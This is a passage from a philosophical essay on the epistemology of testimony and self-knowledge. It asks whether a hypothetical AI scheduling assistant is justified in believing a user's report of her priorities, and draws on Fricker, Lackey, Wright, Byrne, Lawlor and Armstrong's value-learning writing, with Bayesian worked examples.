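Critics who make the charge of gullibility often use two examples. One is Fricker's anonymous blogger. In the other, by Jennifer Lackey, you are walking home and see some aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence for or against either report. If it would be irrational to believe them, as these critics think, then the absence of defeaters is not enough to make belief rational.

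Anti-reductionists can answer the blogger case by pointing out that most adults know what the internet is like, and so have evidence against anonymous bloggers. Simion and Kelp say something similar about a murder suspect and a used-car salesman. The hearer knows what the speaker has reason to say given his position, and that knowledge is already a defeater. To believe him, she needs a positive reason that counters it.

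This reply works, but it narrows the right to believe speakers by default. The more we count general knowledge about people as a defeater, the fewer statements a well-informed hearer may accept without further evidence. If it is common knowledge that people misjudge their own priorities, that may be a defeater for Mara's statement. The anti-reductionist would then tell the assistant to look for positive reasons to believe her, as Fricker would.

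The notebook is a harder case, because you know nothing about aliens that could count against them. Some anti-reductionists say that you may believe it. Green defends them with a parallel case about eyesight. You find yourself in a strange place and seem to see objects through a window, although for all you know it is a screen showing something far away. He asks why, if you may believe your eyes there, you may not believe the notebook. One difference is that you can doubt whether you have understood the notebook before you even ask whether it is true. Lackey points out that you have no reason to think it really is in English, or that it isn't ironic. You also don't know whether aliens write diaries or only novels. An assistant that had learned English grammar but nothing about human life would be in much the same position when it read Mara's message.

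Critics also ask, more generally, why a hearer may believe a speaker when she has no evidence either way about his reliability, since everyone agrees that she should not believe him when she has evidence that he is unreliable. Green replies that the law of fraud makes this distinction. A fraud victim can claim to have relied justifiably on the fraudster's word even if she had no proof of his honesty, but not if she ignored warning signs.

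### How alert must a trusting hearer be?

A hearer might have no defeaters only because she would never notice one. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) discusses Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who thinks so well of people that she never considers that they might be lying or mistaken. When Erika tells her something, there happens to be no reason to doubt it. But Polyanna would have believed Erika even if there had been, and Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified.

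Anti-reductionists can deal with Polyanna by requiring that a hearer would notice defeaters if there were any, a condition that Goldberg and Henderson (2006) defend in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*. Goldberg suggests that much of this monitoring happens subconsciously, as the hearer compares what she hears with what she already believes. An assistant could similarly compare each new message with its records and raise a question only when they conflict.

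Fricker's objection that a right with this condition attached is hardly a right depends on a distinction between two kinds of defeater. Some are strong evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy, while others only raise the question of whether the speaker can be trusted. A hearer who must always watch for the second kind is in effect assessing the speaker. Watching only for strong evidence is a lighter duty, but in Fricker's view not much lighter. She returned to the dispute in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony* (2006), a reply to Goldberg and Henderson.

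Whether she is right depends on how much the condition requires. Simion and Kelp distinguish actively looking for signs of deception from being disposed to respond to them if they appear. A sleeping parent who would wake if the baby cried, for example, is not checking on the baby. If the condition requires only the second, a right to trust is different from a duty to assess, at least for people. Software has to run some comparison to be sensitive to a conflict at all, so for the assistant the difference is in how much it compares.

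Herbert questions whether hearers need to monitor speakers. He argues that because blind trust is also reliable when most speakers are honest, anyone who insists on monitoring must defend it on other grounds. But a high rate of honesty doesn't show that people's reports of their priorities are usually true.

### Sharing the work between speaker and hearer

Lackey (2006), in *It takes two to tango*, thinks each camp makes justification depend on only the speaker or only the hearer. On her view, the hearer needs some positive reasons that don't come from testimony, but only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker must also be reliable. You fail the first condition with the aliens' notebook because you have no positive reasons for relying on it. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions can meet that condition with modest reasons.

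Small children are a difficulty for reductionism, because they may have no reasons for believing a speaker. Lackey replies that anti-reductionists have the same difficulty. A child who cannot appreciate reasons for believing someone presumably cannot appreciate reasons against it either, and so cannot satisfy a condition about defeaters. Goldberg answers that parents satisfy this condition for their children by keeping unreliable speakers away from them.

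Lackey's view describes Mara's case well. The assistant has modest reasons to rely on her, since she has nothing to gain by misleading it, and its belief will be justified if she is a reliable judge of her priorities. But the assistant cannot observe whether she is reliable. It could meet all the view's requirements for a hearer and still not know whether its belief is justified.

Some philosophers trace the right to believe a speaker by default to the assurance she gives when she takes responsibility for the truth of her words. Others trace it to society. Graham, like Simion and Kelp, starts from the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, say 100 euros, and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Purely selfish players would settle on 99 euros for the proposer and one for the responder. In many cultures, though, people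 offer about 40, and responders tend to refuse much smaller offers. Graham concludes that people have internalised norms of fairness and, likewise, a norm of telling the truth, which they often follow against their own interests.

Simion and Kelp point out that behaviour changes when large sums of money are at stake. In the highest-stakes version of one experiment, only one of 24 responders refused. Simion and Kelp prefer to say that norms change what is in a person's interest. People who break a norm risk punishment and a bad reputation, so telling the truth is normally the sensible choice, and lying is worthwhile only when there is an unusually strong reason for it. This makes honesty the default for speakers, so hearers can believe them unless there is reason not to.

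This is a better answer to the problem of lying than Reid's or Burge's, because it explains why people with selfish motives mostly tell the truth. It is less convincing about values. Simion and Kelp's norms also forbid statements made without evidence, which should make speakers more careful. But others can only punish a breach they find out about, and hardly anyone could find out that Mara has misjudged her priorities. Another norm discourages such care, since people expect a mother to say that her children come first and may think badly of her if she doesn't.

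John Greco limits easy trust to members of the same "community of knowers", such as parents and children or teachers and pupils. Statements from outsiders need positive support. Simion and Kelp object that shared membership would justify easy trust in both directions. A child may take her mother's word that the family is moving to Norway, but the mother should not take her small child's word on a technical principle in the theory of knowledge. Greco could say that the child's age is a defeater, a reason not to believe the child. Simion and Kelp reply that if he uses defeaters to handle such cases, he no longer needs a separate rule for outsiders.

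### When the hearer is a machine

Whatever these arguments establish about speakers might seem to apply when the listener is an AI assistant, since Mara is human either way. Their assumptions about hearers are harder to apply to an assistant.

Reid holds that hearers are credulous by nature, whereas an assistant is only as credulous as its designers and training have made it. Alvin Plantinga, who follows Reid, says that testimony is evidence for human beings because their "design plan" has them trust others and suits surroundings in which people generally tell the truth. An assistant literally has a design plan, but whether the plan suits its surroundings depends on whether its users' statements are mostly true. If the designers had good grounds for thinking they are, those grounds are positive reasons of the kind reductionists demand. Much like Goldberg's children, the assistant can then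 trust Mara without having reasons of its own, because someone else has done the checking.

Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that people cannot help combining a speaker's word with everything else they have experienced and believed, and he takes this as a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism. A machine's designers have some choice in the matter. They could have it treat Mara's word as sufficient by itself, or weigh her word against what it knows of other people.

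Burge's argument is the easiest to extend to new cases, at least on the speaker's side, because it is meant to cover any rational source, including Martians. The hearer needs a capacity for understanding and accepting speech that reliably produces true beliefs in normal conditions. Even if an assistant could have one, we still have to say which conditions are normal for it. For people, Graham explains, they are the conditions in which the capacity developed, through evolution and through learning a language. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is presumably its training. But on Burge's account, a hearer keeps her entitlement outside normal conditions, provided that she is functioning properly and has no sign that anything has changed. An assistant trained on frank private diaries could therefore remain entitled to believe users who were trying to impress it, even though their calendars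 would be wrong as a result.

The transcendental argument is weaker for machines than for people. We start confident that people know a great deal from testimony, and we look for an account of testimony on which they do. We need not have the same confidence about a scheduling app. An app with the records of a million users could also check many more everyday statements than Van Cleve has checked in his lifetime, so the premise that independent confirmation is impossible is less plausible for the app.

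Simion and Kelp compare the hearer to a pedestrian crossing on a green light. Even a child who has no idea why drivers stop is entitled to cross, because the drivers do in fact obey the rules. On this account, the assistant wouldn't need to understand the norms of honesty to be entitled to believe Mara, so long as she followed them. But she may not feel bound by them when she is typing into an app, just as plenty of people who would not lie to a friend will give a website a false date of birth. The norms work through approval, reputation and punishment, and an app can provide little of these.

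Shared interests might do more than norms to keep her honest. Simion and Kelp suggest, on Greco's behalf, that members of a community have less reason to lie to one another because false beliefs would harm their shared projects. An assistant that works only for Mara shares such a project with her, since both need her calendar to be correct.

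## Whether reports of values can be checked independently

You can check a stranger's directions by walking three blocks and looking for the hotel. To check Mara's report, the assistant would need another way to find out whether her children come first. Without one, it can hardly meet the reductionist demand for positive reasons to trust her, so it must either trust her without them or form no opinion.

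### Asking people whether people are honest

The app's makers could collect thousands of statements about values, hire people to label each one honest or misleading, and use the labels to teach the assistant which statements to believe. In a post called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that such labels are "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If Mara may be wrong about her priorities, she may also be wrong when she labels her own statement honest. If her sister does the labelling, the assistant is using one person's opinions and biases to assess another's. A third person could check the sister's labels, but that person's judgments would need checking too.

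Global reductionists face a similar regress when they check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's. Carly can sometimes end the regress by looking to see whether there is a puppy, but no labeller can observe Mara's priorities directly.

Armstrong expects that a definition of human values built from statements and labels would be of some use, but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. He would rather first teach the AI to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. The AI would then interpret people's answers in those terms and work out for itself which answers to rely on. He admits that this training also consists of human answers, but replies that some ways of using them work better than others. He is right, and this matters to anyone building an assistant, but people also judge which ways work better, so the method doesn't give the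 assistant evidence independent of what people say.

### Calibrating introspection

Scientists who study consciousness have a similar difficulty with introspection, a person's way of forming judgements about her own mind "from the inside". The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. He wanted to know under what conditions introspection is accurate and which kinds of judgement it gets right (Spener 2015, *Calibrating Introspection*). We can check a thermometer against other thermometers, but a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with people's reports of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), this leaves us to see whether the reports agree with one another and with other evidence, and there is no consensus on how to weigh the results. The psychologist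 Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel analysed a set of introspective reports together in great detail, and at the end Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

Spener proposes checking introspection indirectly, by seeing whether people succeed at things they often rely on it to do. If you are ordering a pizza and want neither to overspend nor to go home hungry, you judge how hungry you feel, and you usually order about the right size. That would be hard to explain if your judgements of your own hunger were worthless. But people sometimes leave a slice or wish for a little more, so the check supports only rough judgements like "I'm very hungry". Spener puts "I like burritos" in the same middling class of judgements, which introspection can be expected to get right.

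She developed a fuller account in her 2024 book *Introspection*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and recollection of past experiences. Each has its own strengths and weaknesses, and how reliable it is depends on how someone uses it. She therefore thinks we have to calibrate introspection case by case.

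Mara's report that she likes early starts passes the test, because people who had no idea what they liked would keep booking mornings they hated. Her report that her children matter more to her than promotion would pass only if she showed a similar ability to choose well, perhaps by accepting jobs she doesn't later regret taking. But she makes few such choices, they take years to turn out well or badly, and she is the main witness to the results.

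Even the pizza check counts the order as a success because we assume that the diner wanted to be full. A learner that seriously considered that she might have been trying to go hungry would also have to consider that the order might have been a failure. Spener need not worry about this possibility, because Spener's opponents doubt introspection but accept that diners want to eat.

### What a weekend's work can show

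Mara's calendar is the assistant's one source of evidence besides what people say. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to put family or career first, and her report is 90 per cent reliable, meaning that she would say "family" with probability 0.9 if family came first and 0.1 if career did. Once she says "family", the probability the assistant assigns to family coming first rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

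Then she works all weekend. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that she would work all weekend if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so they add up to one. Its conclusion depends on its view of her planner, the part of her that turns values into action.

| View of Mara's planner | Chance she works if family comes first | Chance she works if career comes first | Belief that family comes first, after the weekend |
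|---|---|---|---|
| She mostly acts on her priorities | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Her manager's pressure decides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Anti-rational: she mostly acts against her priorities | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

In the first row, for example, the two products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.18 is 69 per cent of their sum. So the same weekend can count against Mara's report, make no difference to it or support it. The numbers in the third row could be right if she takes weekend shifts to pay for her children's school, because working weekends would then be a sign that they come first.

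If an assistant gave the three views equal weight, its belief about her priorities would stay at 0.90 however many weekends she worked, because the first and third rows cancel out. Her work is evidence against her report only to the extent that the assistant already thinks the first view is more likely than the third.

A learner could try to find out which view of how a person turns values into actions is right. Suppose Mara works weekends only when her manager is in town. Most of us would say that she gives in to pressure, but a learner with no assumptions about people could equally say that she values impressing him. Asking her whether she feels pressured produces another report about her own mind. The learner can use her calendar to check her report only if it already has a view of how she turns values into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply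 one.

### Why asking again does not help

The assistant might try to make up for weak evidence by asking Mara about her priorities every morning. So far it has assumed that she is 90 per cent reliable. Suppose instead that it gives a probability of 0.8 to her being 90 per cent reliable on this subject and 0.2 to her being 10 per cent reliable. In the second case, she may be sincere but mistaken about the order of her priorities, and so nearly always report them the wrong way round.

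Starting again from even odds, the assistant's belief that family comes first is 0.74 after one report, 0.79 after two, and just under 0.80 after three. It never goes above 0.80, however many times she repeats the report.

The reason is that two explanations fit her reports equally well. Suppose *k* of her *n* reports say "family". If family comes first and her reliability is *r*, the probability of that run is *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If career comes first and her reliability is 1 − *r*, the probability is the same. A long run of agreeing reports rules out random answers, but it can't show whether she is consistently right or consistently wrong, so the assistant is left with the 0.8 it started with. Had it started with even odds between the two reliabilities, its belief about her family would never have moved from 0.50. In practice, repetition is probably even weaker evidence, because the example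 treats each morning's report as independent, and people tend to repeat yesterday's mistake.

In these terms, default trust is a prior that favours reliability. The assistant starts by assuming, independently of the reports themselves, that reports like Mara's are more likely to be right than wrong. Starting at even odds is also an assumption, though it may look more cautious, and it prevents the assistant from ever learning her priorities by asking her. The assistant needs some evidence from elsewhere about how reliable she is.

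### Borrowing a record from other subjects

The assistant can check many other things Mara says, such as when her train leaves or what she has told her dentist. Suppose it checks ten such statements and finds nine true. That record is about 43 million times as probable if she is 90 per cent reliable on these subjects as if she is 10 per cent reliable. If she is equally reliable about her priorities, the problem described in the last few paragraphs disappears. If the assistant thinks there is only an even chance of this, the highest confidence it can ever reach rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

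Checking reports of values therefore depends on whether a person's record on factual matters carries over to them. Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* proposes that an AI learn to detect lies about factual matters and then apply this skill to statements about values. He acknowledges that this requires a normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. He argues that people's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about either triggers the same responses. This is a reasonable guess, but it only helps to check whether people are sincere, not whether they know their own values.

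Other reports about the mind would provide a better track record for judging competence than the dentist example, because they are closer to Mara's case. Jack and Roepstorff, who defend the use of introspective reports, say that experiments on memory, problem solving and psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli) show that reports are reliable when researchers collect them carefully. But in an experiment on faint lights, the researcher knows what there was to see because she controls the light, and no researcher can control Mara's priorities in that way.

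Her predictions about her own choices offer a closer check on what she says she values. If she says she would turn down a post in Singapore and then takes it, the assistant knows she made some error. But she may have been wrong about what she valued, or right about it and unable to refuse. Fricker's complaint that testimony is a rag-bag applies even to what one person says about herself, so a record of being right about her tastes and about trains is only modest evidence that she is right about her priorities.

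### What people already assume about one another

Despite all this, people seem to work out one another's values every day. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests they can do this because each of us has a model of ourselves, evolution reused it for interpreting others, and these models are similar enough for people to broadly agree.

Armstrong gives an example of such agreement in *Normative assumptions*. People offer less for a product after hearing an irrelevant low number. He expects that they would also offer less if the seller had insulted them, and he imagines a third version in which the insult and the sale are broadcast to the world. The buyers offer less each time, but he calls this a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. Most readers will probably agree, because they share his view that people care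 about insults and reputation but not about random numbers. They could not have learned this from the buyers' behaviour.

With assumptions like these, the assistant can use Mara's weekends as a check. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.70 to the view that she mostly acts on her priorities, 0.25 to pressure from her manager and 0.05 to the anti-rational planner. A working weekend then lowers its belief in her devotion from 0.90 to 0.82. Her sister would probably become a little less sure too, without dismissing what Mara said.

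This is the best reply to the regress because it explains how checking can begin, but it doesn't make the check independent. If everyone around Mara assumes that mothers put their children first, then her sister, her colleagues and the people who label her statements may all agree with her and be wrong. Armstrong also points out that the stories people use to interpret one another are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

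### Do her values fit together?

Mara's reports might also support one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that we can infer some of a person's values from their other values, because people want many things for the sake of something else. Someone who wants to avoid the flu and thinks a vaccine would help will value being vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The assistant could ask Mara twenty smaller questions, such as whether she would accept a better post if her children had to change schools, and check whether her answers fit what she said about promotion.

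When the answers clash, it has to decide which to doubt. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses how an AI might revise its own goals, but his method could apply here too. He suggests seeking overall coherence by resolving each conflict in the way that causes the fewest conflicts elsewhere, without treating any belief or goal as beyond revision. For example, you should doubt your eyes if you see a tiny flying elephant after taking a hallucinogen, but you might revise your beliefs about elephants if you see one in a secret genetics laboratory. Likewise, if nineteen of Mara's answers fit together and one doesn't, the odd one is probably the mistake.

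Checking for coherence helps much less with priorities. Petersen describes how Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored both options on ten objectives and weighted the objectives by importance. Petersen's simplified version uses three objectives and invented scores. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Both sets of weights are consistent with the scores, yet the weights are the priorities that Mara claims to report when she compares her children with promotion.

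After doing the arithmetic, the Raiffas committed themselves in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept. That was sensible, and Mara could do something similar before accepting a promotion. But if she slept badly, we could conclude that she had chosen wrongly only by assuming that the cause was regret and not ordinary nerves.

A set of values can also be coherent and entirely wrong. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake, plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she cares about. If we reverse the sign of every one of Mara's values, the sums still hold. A woman who wants the flu and therefore avoids the vaccine is as coherent as one who dreads the flu and gets vaccinated. So we cannot use coherence, or repetition, to tell Mara's values from their exact opposites. Petersen accepts that coherence is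 not enough unless some goals are already in place. In an earlier paper, *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), he mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims for as much suffering as possible.

A more likely danger is that Mara thinks of herself as a devoted mother and answers all twenty questions to fit that image. Her answers will agree, but they won't be independent evidence of her values, because they all come from the same image. A conflict doesn't always reveal a mistake either. A reader commenting under *Normative assumptions* points out that someone who keeps choosing in circles might enjoy it.

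### Trust without evidence

Each of these checks can catch some errors, but each relies on an assumption about as doubtful as Mara's report. Like the transcendental argument, the checks leave open whether the assistant has a right to trust her or should suspend judgement. The philosopher Crispin Wright offers a way to decide in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), where he asks when a person may rationally trust something without evidence.

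Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. You are relying on your eyes and your memory, and you haven't tested either today. You could have your eyes tested, but you would need them to read the optician's report. Wright concludes that nobody can check every presupposition of an inquiry, meaning everything that one would have to believe in order to take its results seriously. He proposes that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

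1. We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

He adds that the inquiry should be one we need to carry out, or at least one from which we may gain and cannot lose.

The assistant's inquiry relies on the assumption that what people say about their own values is mostly right. This assumption easily meets the first condition for reports of tastes, but less clearly for reports of priorities. It seems to meet the second condition, since the labels, the calendar and the coherence test all rest on assumptions that are no more secure than this one.

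These conditions might seem to justify trusting any crank whose claims are hard to test. Wright considers someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice, and answers that we could easily discredit the method by more secure means. If our means were no more secure than the dice, he says, "we'd have to admit to a stand-off and suspend judgement." Now imagine a fortune-teller who claims to read people's deepest priorities in their handwriting, and says that Mara cares most about promotion. Unlike a prediction about a race, this claim can't be checked against a result. If being uncheckable were enough to earn trust, the fortune-teller would deserve as much trust as Mara, and the assistant would have to suspend judgement between them.

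An inquiry into people's values can do without handwriting but not without their word, which favours Mara. Even the fortune-teller's customers judge her by asking themselves whether her readings ring true. Our inability to check reports of values only removes one objection to trusting them. The right to trust them comes from our need to rely on them in any inquiry into values. This supports a general presumption that such reports are right more often than wrong. It gives much less support to any particular report about priorities, just as being entitled to trust your eyes doesn't guarantee that there are 26 books.

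It also doesn't follow that the assistant may act on everything it is entitled to presume. Wright describes a starving Crusoe who finds strange fruit on his island. He has no evidence that it is edible, but he should eat it, because the worst it could do to him is no worse than starving. The assistant is in that position, or close to it, when Mara says she likes early starts, but not when declining a meeting could lose her a promotion. Wright does say that anyone who has to make decisions is entitled to trust that she knows her own relevant wishes, but that entitlement belongs to Mara, who can't avoid making decisions about her life, whereas the assistant can always leave them to her.

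A further question is how much doubt an entitled hearer may set aside. Wright thinks an entitlement must be to trust that something is true, not just to act as if it were, because nobody can rationally form beliefs by a method while undecided about whether it works. He worries that the lack of evidence might then spread to everything we believe on that basis. He answers that the risk affects only our claim to know that we have good evidence, not the belief itself. This answer is hard to apply to an assistant that reasons with probabilities. In the earlier example, the assistant's doubt about Mara's reliability kept its belief about her children from rising above 0.80. If it set that doubt aside and treated her as certainly 90 per cent reliable, with each report as independent evidence, hearing her say the same sentence on three mornings would raise its belief to 0.999.

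## First-person authority as better knowledge of oneself

On Wright's argument, the assistant is entitled to trust Mara because it cannot do without her word. Most people would say, more simply, that she is talking about herself and ought to know. If a colleague says that Mara puts her children first, we may ask how he can tell, but it would be odd to ask Mara that if she said it herself. Philosophers say that people have first-person authority when they speak about their own minds. The usual explanation is that people know their own minds better than anyone else does. If that is true of values, the assistant has a positive reason to believe every user of the app, even a new one.

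### What the authority leaves out

Few philosophers today think that people are infallible about all their mental states, meaning that they cannot be mistaken about being in them, or omniscient, meaning that being in a state is enough for knowing that one is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate actually trusts her mother, but she believes the therapist because she trusts him. So she wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother, which counts against infallibility, and she doesn't know that she trusts her, which counts against omniscience.

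One could reply that Kate's "I distrust my mother" only repeats her therapist's opinion, and that she didn't learn it in the way people normally learn about themselves. That is a fair defence of first-person authority, but it doesn't help the assistant much. Mara's authority when she says "my children come first" depends on how she came to think so, and the assistant sees only what she says. She may have picked it up from her own mother or from a book about parenting.

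Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of access to one's own mind. People have *peculiar* access if they can find out about their own minds by a method that nobody else can use. They have *privileged* access if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's minds. Someone may have a private way of telling that she is anxious and still be worse at telling than her friends. Privilege also varies with the topic. When Byrne's office worker Jim says he wants a cup of tea, people would rarely question it, but they might well question his claim that he wants to run the company. Jim earns his authority about tea by drinking it and looking satisfied, but Mara has few chances to earn authority about her priorities.

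### Looking inward

On the acquaintance account, which goes back at least to Descartes, people are directly aware of some of their mental states. You might infer from wet pavement that it rained last night, and be wrong because a street-cleaning lorry had wet it. You don't have to infer a pain from evidence like this. Many philosophers think that how a pain feels and what it is are the same thing, which leaves little room for error. William James pointed out that you must still classify the feeling correctly, for example as pain rather than cold.

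Mara can be acquainted with the pang she feels when she misses bedtime, but her priority is not a feeling. Philosophers usually take a lasting desire to consist at least partly in dispositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, wanting lemonade partly consists in being disposed to go to the fridge when you think there is some there, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking it. A priority between children and promotion involves far more, including what Mara would choose and what she would regret over years of situations that mostly haven't happened. Unlike a pain, it is never wholly present in a single moment. The pang is only indirect evidence of her priority, and plain guilt would feel much the same.

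Locke thought that people perceive their own minds by something like an internal sense. In modern versions, a monitoring mechanism takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it, perhaps by copying its content. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if people knew their minds this way, a perfectly rational person could lack the mechanism and would have to notice herself taking aspirin to learn that she had a headache. He thinks no rational person could be like that. Amy Kind replied that his argument doesn't show how people know their own minds, so even if he is right, they might still do it by inner sense.

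An internal scanner could report Mara's priority by copying a ranking stored in her mind, but if the priority is a large set of dispositions, there may be no such ranking. Paul Boghossian argued more generally that inner observation cannot reveal the relations to behaviour and circumstances that make a state the desire it is. Others answer that you can recognise a state without identifying those relations, much as you can recognise a banknote without knowing what makes it money. This seems plausible for thirst, which Mara has felt and quenched many times, but less so for a priority she has seldom had to act on.

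### Looking outward

Gareth Evans noticed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world politics and not your own mind. Philosophers call this method transparency, because you look through the belief to what it is about. Byrne states it as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The rule works even though you don't believe everything that is true, because you can apply it only to what you already take to be true, and so believe. If Jim thinks it is raining when the rain stopped an hour ago, he is wrong about the weather but still right that he believes it is raining. If he used the same rule to work out what his officemate Pam believes, it would constantly mislead him.

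Several philosophers have doubted that anything similar works for desire. Byrne considers the rule that if doing something is the best option, you should believe you want to do it, but rejects it because of two cases. You may want to eat sushi even though the Indian restaurant is better. Or you may choose the Indian restaurant as the least bad option, to avoid offending a tedious companion, and not want to go at all. He therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning that the option has qualities such as being pleasant or delicious. He denies that this makes the rule circular, because when you decide whether a meal is desirable, you think about the food and the taxi ride, and hardly ever about whether you want it.

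The new rule can still give the wrong answer. Byrne describes someone lying miserably on a sofa who knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable but has no wish to go. He answers that people usually want what they judge desirable, so the rule mostly works. He adds that the person on the sofa won't apply it, because she can see that she intends to stay there even though there is no good reason to.

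*Knowing Our Desires* argues that what we want and what we judge desirable differ too often for us to learn our desires from judgments of value. You may believe your dentist that flossing is desirable but have no wish to floss, or want another drink while judging it a bad idea. A rule that required only that an option have something in its favour could account for the drink, but it would also lead you to conclude that you want to burn the family photographs for warmth on a cold night. Byrne's rule avoids that conclusion by requiring the option to be desirable overall, but then it has trouble explaining how you know you want the drink. Byrne's rule is most convincing in cases like the one that opens Marcus's *Knowing what you Want*, in which a hungry person studies a menu and cares only about eating something delicious.

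Mara's case is very different from choosing from a menu, because people have told her all her life that children matter more than careers. If she answers the assistant by considering which is worth more, she will probably say "my children" whatever she actually wants, and the assistant will record a moral judgment as a fact about her. Byrne also sets aside preference, as distinct from desire. Knowing that you want to go to both restaurants doesn't tell you which you want more.

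The outward method may also give you a new opinion instead of revealing the one you had before, for example when you think about world politics. If Mara hadn't thought seriously about promotion until the app asked her, her answer may be a good guide to what she will do next month, provided she doesn't change her mind, but a poor explanation of how she spent her weekends last year.

Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, thinks that "desirable" is ambiguous and that on neither meaning can we learn what we desire by judging what is desirable. If it means good, the judgment can differ from the desire, since people often judge it good to cycle to work and still want to drive. If it means attractive to me, I need to know some of my desires already to make the judgment. His alternative comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that desires show in how the world seems to us. To someone who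 wants to be at work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up, and to someone thirsty a glass of water looks inviting. On this view, you find out what you want by keeping your mind on the thing and noticing how it strikes you. Someone considering a change of job might notice whether her commute seems arduous and whether a day with her colleagues seems appealing.

*Knowing Our Desires* considers a similar view and prefers it to Byrne's, because you can judge that flossing is desirable without its looking desirable to you, but raises two difficulties for it. The first is that children of about two and a half already understand that different people want different things, some time before they contrast their own beliefs with other people's. That would be surprising if they learned their desires from what looked like qualities of the objects themselves. This seems less of a problem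 for Webber, since on his account people attend to how things seem *to them*. The second is that attractive appearances seem to show what we like, and liking something is different from being moved to get it. Promotion might look rather dull to Mara whenever she pictures it, yet she might still go into the office every Saturday to get it.

In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel tries to drown his cats to prove that he is not sentimental, but at the river he finds that he can't. He had seen how he behaved with them but had misread it, and Webber thinks he should have paid attention to how much they appealed to him. That advice suits Daniel's case, but Sartre also thought that desires rest on larger projects and the values at their core, and that people may need a special kind of psychoanalyst to discover which project lies behind a desire. So Mara could see clearly what appeals to her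 and still be wrong about why.

### Working it out from evidence

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, argues that people often have to find out what they want by inference. In her example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She doesn't know whether she wants another child. Later, while putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tells herself "I want another child" to see whether it seems right. If every baby she imagines is just like her son, the better explanation may be that she wants to experience his childhood again.

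Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation, because Katherine is looking for the desire that best explains her feelings and mental images. Two signs suggest she has found it. The desire explains why her thoughts keep returning to babies, and once she accepts it, she stops asking "do I want this?" and starts asking "how might we?" Neither sign is conclusive, because some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they come up with and try to live by it. An answer Mara typed in ten seconds while setting up an app could easily be that kind of answer.

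Shoemaker would say that a rational person who wants something can tell that they want it simply by considering whether to accept it. Lawlor imagines someone offering Katherine another child. Katherine would hardly know her answer at once, and would have to pay attention to what the offer made her imagine and feel.

Peter Carruthers proposes that people have a single "mindreading" system, which evolved for understanding others and which they later turned on themselves. Quassim Cassam defends a similarly broad view in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*. In one of his examples, a diner orders champagne and realises, as soon as he has spoken, that he wants a vodka martini. An obvious objection is that people usually know they want a drink without inferring it. Cassam answers that the inference may be too quick to notice. He adds that when you tell a waiter you'd like something cool, you are placing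 an order, not describing your mind. Much of what Mara types is similar. "I want Saturday free" is mainly an instruction, and the assistant can block out the day without deciding whether she is right about what she wants.

Self-interpretation is more likely than the other methods to identify Mara's priorities, because it can draw on years of evidence. But it gives her a more modest kind of authority. She knows what she daydreams about on the train and how she felt when a colleague got the job she had applied for, and the assistant doesn't. She is therefore better informed, though not necessarily more impartial. She also has to rely on assumptions about how minds work to interpret this evidence. Katherine, for example, assumes that people imagine what they want, but they also imagine what they dread.

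Mara therefore has a version of the assistant's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, not her private evidence, but she must already know what that evidence means before she can use it. The same would be true of anyone reading the thoughts of Alice, the poker player in their example. Mara learned what a pang at bedtime is supposed to mean from the people around her, and they may have taught her wrongly.

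### Davidson and the interpreter's presumption

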